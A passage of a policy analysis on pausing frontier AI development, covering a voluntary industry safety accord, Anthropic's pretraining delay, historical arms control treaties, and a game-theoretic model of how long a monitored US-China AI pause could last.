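The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each grading only its own.

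The accord includes no rules on autonomous weapons and no limit on the speed of development. A company could put all four layers in place and still improve its models twice as fast as before. The accord is more useful as preparation for a law, because the companies would already have the auditors and committees that a law would rely on. Its signatories accepted that a law might make sense later. The president's signature may also reassure companies that his administration won't sue them for meeting to discuss safety standards, but state governments and private parties could still bring competition cases.

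### Anthropic's November delay

Amodei went further in his second essay, on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 more, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

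Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers may use the model as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal work.

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer version of this wait, initially 60 to 90 days, on every frontier company. He also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and government power to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he believes only a law can secure wide compliance. OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence appeared a few hours later.

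### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks. Lifland and others there used a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research, which projects when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating that research. Researchers can add a restriction to the model and see how much later the milestones arrive. The inputs are very uncertain, so the model produces a wide range of delays. Lifland thinks the median is slightly too low.

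The effect is small because most of the work continues. While the large training run is on hold, Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas on a smaller scale, with help from existing models. The run can later benefit from what they learn.

The 14-day wait looks more valuable in the same model, as long as Anthropic maintains it throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The delays add up because the rule applies to each new AI model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

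In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would lose little by waiting, because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei's proposed law would fall well short of the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

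Both sets of estimates rely on the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The model's makers also expect very fast progress. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Someone who expects slower progress can reasonably doubt the exact numbers. But on almost any forecast, a company that postpones one training run and continues the rest of its research will lose much less than six weeks.

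### Sincere restraint, marketing or a gift to China

The best evidence that Anthropic is sincere is that it has made real sacrifices. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Moving more than 100 specialists away from improving models is also a sacrifice.

Sincere people might still refuse to stop alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines that AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic had an even chance of finishing first, staying in the race would give an overall chance of 70%, compared with 60% if it stopped. But that advantage would disappear if Anthropic's presence made everyone hurry enough to lower both chances by ten percentage points. Zvi's complaint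 that Anthropic encourages others to race is therefore serious.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* presents the commercial interpretation of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to start. Its share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. After its shares began trading on 19 November, the company presented the delay as leadership on safety. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. The critic still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

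Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise the essay caused. If investors do reward caution, commercial motives would make restraint more durable, and Amodei's sincerity would matter less. If they simply expected the delay to cost almost nothing, they might react very differently to a year-long delay.

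On present evidence, the delay looks like a sincere but small concession, more useful as practice than as protection. If the AI Futures Project is right, it lets China gain only a few days on Anthropic and nothing on OpenAI or Google. An advocate of racing could still argue that it helps China, where Moonshot and Zhipu were pressing ahead in September, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and Amodei considers it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the delay is too short to reduce the danger, it can hardly be long enough to give away the American lead.

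### What would make restraint among companies stable

Companies are less bound to race than states are, because a law can take away the reward for going first. The law would have to cover every company able to reach the frontier, including those that are behind and have the most to gain from ignoring a voluntary pause. The penalty would also have to exceed the profit from an early release, and that profit could be billions of dollars. If the government exempted models for the armed forces, companies could continue the race under military contracts.

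The limit must be on something outsiders can check. A 14-day wait is easy to time, but safety work is exempt, and the company decides which work counts as safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea as one measure among several but warns that companies could game it. For instance, a company might train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text less well. Evaluators inside the companies could catch such tricks if the companies gave them the promised access.

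An American law would be stable only while its supporters believed that China could not exploit it. Congress could impose a wait of 60 or 90 days without China's agreement, because the American lead is longer than that. If a halt lasted several years, the companies under it would soon have a strong argument for repeal.

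## When states have limited weapons they wanted

A lasting halt to AI development would require governments to give up a technology that their armed forces want. Rival states have accepted such limits on battleships, biological weapons and nuclear missiles. These agreements worked better for weapons that were large and slow to build than for those a state could make in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

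### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop most battleship construction for ten years. The treaty limited each ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. It also capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships at 525,000 for the United States and for Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

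Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, so the three largest navies gave up a lot. The United States abandoned a building programme that might have given it the world's strongest fleet. Britain, which had had the strongest navy for over a century, accepted equality with the Americans. Japan settled for 60% of the American total, although its admirals had wanted 70%.

The treaty had no inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that it needed none, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. A navy might hide a small excess in tonnage, but this would make little difference.

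The limits on battleships lasted 14 years. Navies competed in cruisers instead, until a second treaty in 1930 restricted those too. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old maximum size. Japan hid the ship behind screens, and American intelligence long underestimated the size of its guns. Even battleships were easy to monitor only when their owners were not trying hard to hide them.

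### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His advisers thought the United States would give up very little, because biological weapons were unpredictable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that such cheap weapons would mainly help weaker enemies.

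The convention also had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

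The convention is still in force, and most of its members appear to comply. But for about 20 years it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of its two most powerful members. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise. Inspections would have been difficult, because a factory can use the same fermentation tanks for vaccines and for weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly to protect drug companies' secrets.

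### Missiles and missile defence

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, together known as SALT I. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Both countries gave up on building a nationwide shield, which would probably have led the other side to build more missiles.

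Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration had several aims in the ABM Treaty. Governments may negotiate to reduce weapons, to make war less likely or to gain an advantage over a rival, and they often want all three. The freeze on launchers also left each side free to compete in other ways. Neither the treaty nor the freeze limited how many warheads a missile could carry, and both countries added thousands over the next decade.

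Under SALT I, each side checked the other by satellite, which Coe and Vaynman argue is why the talks succeeded when similar ones in 1964 had failed. By 1972 satellites could reliably count missile silos without anyone entering the other country.

Both countries roughly kept to the launcher limits until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned them. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, even though the Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, complained that the United States is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The radar case partly supports this, since the United States stayed in the treaty. But under American pressure, the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

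The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against smaller countries such as North Korea. New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* considers the damage to arms control fairly modest. Russia withdrew from START II the day after the US left the ABM Treaty, but START II had never taken effect, and Russia also signed a new agreement on strategic weapons that year.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Satellites could lose track of the trucks that carried these missiles, so the two countries accepted inspections. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

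### From START to the end of New START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads under its counting rules, down from more than 10,000. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side gave up less military power than these cuts suggest, because it could still destroy the other.

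New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to the war and to American worries that the US arsenal was too small now that China was expanding its own. An American–Chinese limit on AI could also end if another country caught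 up and made the limit less acceptable to one side.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

Arms races are puzzling because they waste money. If two states could foresee the balance of power a race would produce, both would be better off agreeing to that balance and keeping the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can let inspectors in to prove that it is complying. But inspectors may also learn things that would help the other state attack.

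An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the other side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement.

An example with invented numbers, based on their model, shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state that cheats has a 20% chance of finishing a banned weapon before anyone can stop it. Trying lowers its payoff by 1, and having the weapon is worth 20 more than being punished for cheating. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 20 − 1, or 3. The agreement is worth 5 to the state, which loses that value if it finishes the weapon or if inspectors detect the attempt. If inspectors detect unsuccessful attempts with probability p, the state's expected loss is 5 × (0.2 + 0.8p). To deter cheating, they must catch at least 50% of unsuccessful attempts. If the weapon is worth 25 instead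 of 20, they must catch at least 75%.

If inspections able to catch more than 60% would expose the state's defences to attack, the rivals could ban the first weapon but not the second, even though they have more reason to fear the second.

The level of a limit also affects how much monitoring it needs. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a technically advanced state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less when the state already has 100. An AI ceiling would share this advantage if slightly better AI brought only slightly more power. But if a small violation could set off rapid self-improvement, it would be extremely dangerous.

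Iraq shows how serious this problem can be. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that organised his personal security. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

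The same difficulty prevented limits on armies and air forces between the world wars. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so an agreement would have needed intrusive inspections. Britain refused them partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

Verifying limits on battleships and missile silos exposed few military secrets, because each side could watch them from outside. For the INF Treaty, negotiators had to limit what inspections would reveal. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later proposed access to just one production site, where a sensor would detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.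 Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but they are few, and other explanations sometimes fit them too. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union. By 1972 its satellites had improved, and the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. Either change might explain why the later talks succeeded.

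In their model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, rivals could always reach an agreement, no matter how decisive the weapon was. They could monitor each other closely enough to notice cheating immediately, and would then respond just as they would have without an agreement. This result is less reassuring for an AI halt, because a state that had disbanded its research teams would take longer to respond than one that had never stopped.

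### Do rivals agree only when they are equal?

Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under President Biden, thinks an AI agreement is extremely unlikely for now. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that rivals have agreed to limit strategic weapons only when they were already about equal or when one had decided it could not win. START and New START set equal limits. In 1987, the Soviet Union accepted the INF Treaty, which favoured the United States, after Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford the arms race.

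McGuire finds no case in which a leader gave up its overall advantage by treaty, or in which a trailing state accepted limits on a critical technology while it still hoped to catch up. China's history supports him. It denounced the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and exploded its first nuclear bomb the following year.

But most of McGuire's evidence comes from one rivalry. His second situation is also hard to test, because signing is often the best evidence that a state has given up. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* examines a wider range of agreements and questions the assumption that negotiators must preserve parity.

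The Washington Naval Treaty, the best precedent for a limit among unequal rivals, fits McGuire's claim badly, though it does not strictly contradict it because his claim concerns agreements between two countries. Britain, the leader, gave up its lead, although it would probably have lost it anyway if the Americans had kept building. Japan accepted second-class status but kept competing by putting more effort into cruisers, submarines and naval aircraft. Its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, believed that without a treaty the United States would build a much larger fleet and leave Japan even further behind.

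Katō's reasoning supports the opposite view, that a state falling behind gains most from a freeze. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI is at level 100 and Chinese AI at 90, and that the gap grows by five levels a year. After three years China would be 25 levels behind, so a freeze now, which would keep it ten behind, would be better for it. But if China expects to catch up within those three years, the same freeze would prevent it from doing so. McGuire says China still believes it can overtake the United States, which would make a freeze unattractive.

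If both countries had to stop at a shared ceiling of level 100, however, China could keep improving until it got there, and would end up equal even if it had been falling behind. MIRI's draft treaty resembles a freeze, since it would leave each side with its existing models, whereas Plan A's ceiling would give China time to catch up. The obstacle to a ceiling is therefore more likely to be American reluctance to give up a lead.

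Statements from both the United States and China suggest that China would find a permanent disadvantage hard to accept. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In October, *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper, warned that the language of arms control could be a way to make existing technological inequalities permanent.

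The ABM Treaty suggests that a leader might accept equality with a rival when an advantage would be of little use. According to McGuire, the United States had better missile defence technology but gave up its advantage because the Soviet Union could overwhelm any shield with cheap extra missiles. If American leaders came to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, they would have a similar reason to stop, since winning the race would not give them a usable weapon.

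### Widening the lead before negotiating

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the leaders' summit in May 2026, McGuire argued that the United States should convince China that it cannot catch up in AI, and should restrict talks to safety until it has done so. He estimated that much tighter chip controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. In his view, once China felt threatened by American AI, it would have a reason to accept limits on both countries, and to comply for fear that the United States would use its superior AI to detect cheating.

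McGuire doubts that China would negotiate sincerely now. He writes that the US sent technical experts to the two governments' first AI dialogue in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Chinese military strategists believe that arms control weakened the Soviet Union. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which was followed within nine months by the first US–Soviet hotline and the test ban. McGuire considers it irresponsible to wait for a comparable AI disaster.

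The Trump administration has adopted only part of this approach. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent saying in May that the United States could hold useful talks with China "because we are in the lead". AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* quotes him calling it "of utmost importance" to keep that lead, but also reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. By September the administration had not sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. One reason for restraint is that China could cut off rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for precision weapons.

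The administration also hasn't waited for a larger lead before talking to China. In November the two countries planned to share methods of testing AI and to set up the incident channel they had agreed on in September, The Straits Times reported. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes such steps as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they limit neither country's AI and have no means of verification. This makes them easy to agree on while the race continues.

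The INF Treaty is the best precedent for McGuire's plan, but pressure was only one reason it succeeded. Gorbachev was a new leader who reassessed what his generals told him, and the Americans had found a less intrusive way to inspect. New Books Network's "Jane Vaynman, *Enemies in Agreement*" describes her recent argument that uncertainty from political change, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible. Export controls cannot determine when a leader like Gorbachev will come to power in China.

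The 1960s are a worse precedent for him. After the Cuban Missile Crisis made its nuclear inferiority obvious, the Soviet Union began a huge build-up. It agreed with the United States to limit missile numbers only after it had caught up. A wider American lead in AI might similarly push China to spend more on its own chips. Even if China eventually signed an agreement, Japan's departure from the naval treaties suggests that China might leave once it no longer felt weak.

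Waiting also has risks. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a general choice between securing an agreement's shared benefits and holding out for better terms. With missiles, holding out mostly meant paying for more of them. If AI is advancing as fast as the developers report, the United States might get its two-year lead only after both countries had passed the level at which they should have stopped. In September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the two governments to discuss a slower pace. It did not expect a treaty soon but thought the danger made it foolish not to try.

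### What is different about AI

AI resembles biological weapons more than battleships, because civilian and military users need the same chips and often the same models. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how a technology's civilian and military uses affect the prospects for arms control. Their later chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone", where the two uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Checking an AI model might require access to its algorithms and training data, which could expose commercial and military secrets. By comparison, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's armed forces.

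Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members might use separate hardware or technical markers for AI in weapons. These measures could make later limits on particular weapons easier to check, but they would not stop anyone from building superintelligence in a civilian laboratory.

Software is also easy to copy. The Soviet Union would have needed a factory and months of work to replace a missile it had destroyed, but a government that deletes a model can keep a copy on a few storage drives. Past experience with destroying weapons is therefore a poor guide to getting rid of dangerous models, which supports MIRI's case for setting a limit before anyone has trained them.

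Chips are much easier to limit than models. Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, and chipmakers rely on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Vaynman and Volpe, however, say that AI lacks such choke points. They point out that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek built competitive models despite American chip controls. Even so, chip shortages have held back some Chinese developers.

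Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. The first is relatively easy to check because the plants are large, few and slow. The second would require inspections at many military bases, since a small team could do the work quickly and disguise it. Making advanced chips is more like producing bomb material, while improving a model with chips a country already has is more like turning existing material into bombs.

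Writing for NIPP, Dodge and Hochberg argue that the traditional method of counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete mainly over chips, factories, talent and energy. Chips and factories can at least be counted, but capping them would also restrict hospitals, banks and laboratories. Coe and Vaynman point out that governments between the world wars could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but they would also have lost civilian cars and lorries.

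## Why a fixed limit becomes harder to hold over time

A battleship took years to build in 1936, just as it had in 1922, so navies had about as much warning of cheating at the end of the Washington treaty as at the start. A fixed limit on AI would give less and less warning, because chips would get cheaper, researchers would find methods that needed fewer of them, and followers would learn what the leaders knew.

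Past rates of progress suggest how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model just above the ceiling costs $1 billion to train. If chips kept getting cheaper as fast as Epoch AI found, and methods kept improving as fast as Scher and colleagues estimated, the model would cost about $220 million after one year and $11 million after three. After three years, cheaper chips alone would cut the cost to about $300 million, and better methods alone would cut it to about $37 million.

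As the price of breaking the limit falls, more groups could afford to do it. The United States and China could already afford the full price, so the time a secret project would take matters most between them. Their agreement depends on the response window, the time each has to respond to the other's breakout.

### A leader and a follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how fast the response window shrinks during a pause, and when the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive. The model has a leading country and a follower. AI capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

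Compute, K, grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀e^(gt)

Here t is the number of months since the start, K₀ is the initial amount of compute, and g is its growth rate. Gan sets g so that compute doubles every six months, whether or not the countries pause.

The leader's capability grows each month by

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

The share of compute that goes to capability research is x, which is 50% at full speed. The productivity of research, φ, rises with capability because better AI helps researchers more. In the example, φ increases tenfold as capability goes from 0 to 1. The exponent ε determines how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan sets it at ½, so four times as much compute makes research twice as fast.

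The follower's capability, F_B, grows each month by

a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first part is the follower's own research. It starts at a basic speed, a, and accelerates as the follower gets more compute and better AI. The growth rate γ is half of g, so extra compute doubles the speed of research every 12 months. The second part is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap between them, about 10.6% in the example. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

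The follower begins six months behind, at about −0.058 on the capability scale. In the first month, it gains about 0.006 through diffusion and only 0.0014 through its own research.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer. When the gap has halved, so has the monthly gain from diffusion, and the last stretch depends mostly on the follower's own slower research. If that research ran at a constant speed, the follower would catch up in

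ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

months, where G is the gap when the leader stops. In the full model, where research accelerates, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

This favours the leader, but the result follows partly from the assumptions. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. This implied that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, a share nobody has measured directly.

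A leader could also slow down without stopping. Gan finds that it could cut the share of compute it spends on capability research from 50% to about 0.86% without the follower ever overtaking it. But the follower might end up only just behind, which would leave the leader almost no time to respond to a surprise.

A country that slows down alone can raise the overall danger. In the model, two countries racing at full speed have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader adopts a domestic rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk would exceed a ceiling, its own risk falls from 75% to 65%, but the combined risk rises to 97%. The follower ignores the rule and catches up just when the systems are most dangerous. A rule that makes researchers work with older models, similar in kind to the waiting period Amodei proposes, raises the combined risk to 87%. These results depend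 on the follower taking much less care and continuing to race whatever the leader does.

A joint pause avoids this problem because both countries stop improving capability but continue safety research. In the example, a year of the leader's normal safety work cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. The risk is 27% after a 12-month pause and 7% after a 24-month pause. But these figures assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

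### The response window during a pause

During a joint pause, the follower stays just as far behind in capability, but its compute keeps growing. If it starts cheating after 12 months, its own research runs twice as fast as it would have at the start, and after 24 months, four times as fast. The time it needs to catch up therefore falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

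An inspection standard that works at first can later become too slow to be useful. Suppose inspectors promise to catch any secret project within a year. If the follower starts one at month 12 and the inspectors find it ten months later, they have kept their promise, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

Gan calculates the response window as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, the leader can restart at once, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

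### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks whether each government would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each values survival at 1 and control over the other at 4, and expects half of that control if neither gains a decisive lead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoffs are then:

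| Outcome | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advances while the other waits | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race if there is no monitoring. Monitoring can change their choice, because a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme, and the cheater's payoff is then only 1.0.

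A side that cheats successfully gains 2.2 more than it would in a race, while honest cooperation gains it 1.5 more. Cheating therefore has no advantage over cooperating if its chance of success is at most 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or about 68%. If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average, the chance that they miss a secret project for w months is e^(−mw). For that chance to be 68% or lower, m × w must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, inspectors must average 0.032 discoveries a month, or about one every 31 months. A shorter window requires more frequent discoveries.

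Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, the number of discoveries a month. Since a country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, it will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors can deter cheating only if the follower needs at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.89 months, to catch up. The catch-up time falls below that 18.9 months into the pause. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but the two countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

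Gan's standard for deterrence only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and it leaves a secret project with a 68% chance of success. A government that feared for its survival might insist on a chance below 10%. By Gan's formula, this would take six times as much monitoring at the start, and each country would pay about 5.2 for a benefit of 1.5. The agreement could begin only if monitoring cost less than a third as much as in the example.

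### How the date changes

Gan varies the inputs to see how long the agreement can last:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
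| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader's secret projects also get faster | 12.4 |
| Getting from 0 to 1 takes 36 months | 19.1 |

If monitoring costs half as much, a 3.45-month window is enough, and the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the window would have to be almost 14 months, which is longer than the actual window even at the start.

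Less obviously, the agreement could last longer if the follower did safety research faster. In the main example, the follower builds up safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader. If the agreement made it match the leader's pace, the simulated risk after a 36-month joint pause would fall by 32%, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same percentage cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs, which becomes 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth about 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more to prevent it. The countries then need a window of only 5.44 months, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. Inspectors would also have to check the safety work, which would be worthwhile if it raised the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

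The last two rows of the table cover the leader's temptation to cheat and the speed of AI progress. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret project by the leader. If growing compute shortens that time too, the agreement ends sooner because the follower is more exposed. The overall speed of AI progress has very little effect on when the agreement ends, which is reassuring because experts disagree so much about that speed.

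### Which results depend on assumptions

In the model, if both countries stay at a fixed level while the follower's compute grows, the follower's catch-up time keeps falling towards zero. If payoffs and monitoring costs stay constant, the agreement eventually fails. Cheaper inspections or a growing fear of catastrophe could offset the effect of the shorter catch-up time.

The date of 18.9 months is much less reliable. Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the values of survival and control for illustration, and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of the last two. The follower's path is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the growth of compute is an assumption. Epoch AI's figures for chip sales show slower growth. If total compute grew at that rate, the window would shrink more slowly.

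The result also depends on what counts as winning. Gan treats overtaking the paused leader as gaining a decisive position. But in the example, even if the follower cheats from the first day and nobody reacts until the pause ends at month 36, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Overtaking matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to launch a cyberattack or sabotage the leader's data centres. If only finishing first matters, this follower has little reason to cheat.

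The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, while the simulation gives 80%. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first do better to keep waiting than to join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a variant where racing carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

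The model also leaves out false alarms, changes in investment, and the chance to renegotiate. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because each side would have future benefits to lose. The model is still a good reason to make inspections stricter as a pause goes on, but because of these omissions, negotiators can't use it to predict how long a real treaty would last.

### Rivals with similar resources

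In the main example, the follower is weak on its own, with research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. If it had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it would make up a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which the countries would not agree to at the original cost of monitoring. At half that cost they could start an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

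China is somewhere in between. 80,000 Hours estimates that it has about a sixteenth of America's AI compute, which in Gan's model would let it do research a quarter as fast. In the paper's closest case, the follower does research 27% as fast as the leader and gets 61% of its initial progress through diffusion, and the agreement lasts eight months. The comparison is rough because a country's total compute differs from the amount its best research project can use. But it suggests that 18.9 months may be optimistic for the United States and China even if Gan's other assumptions are right.

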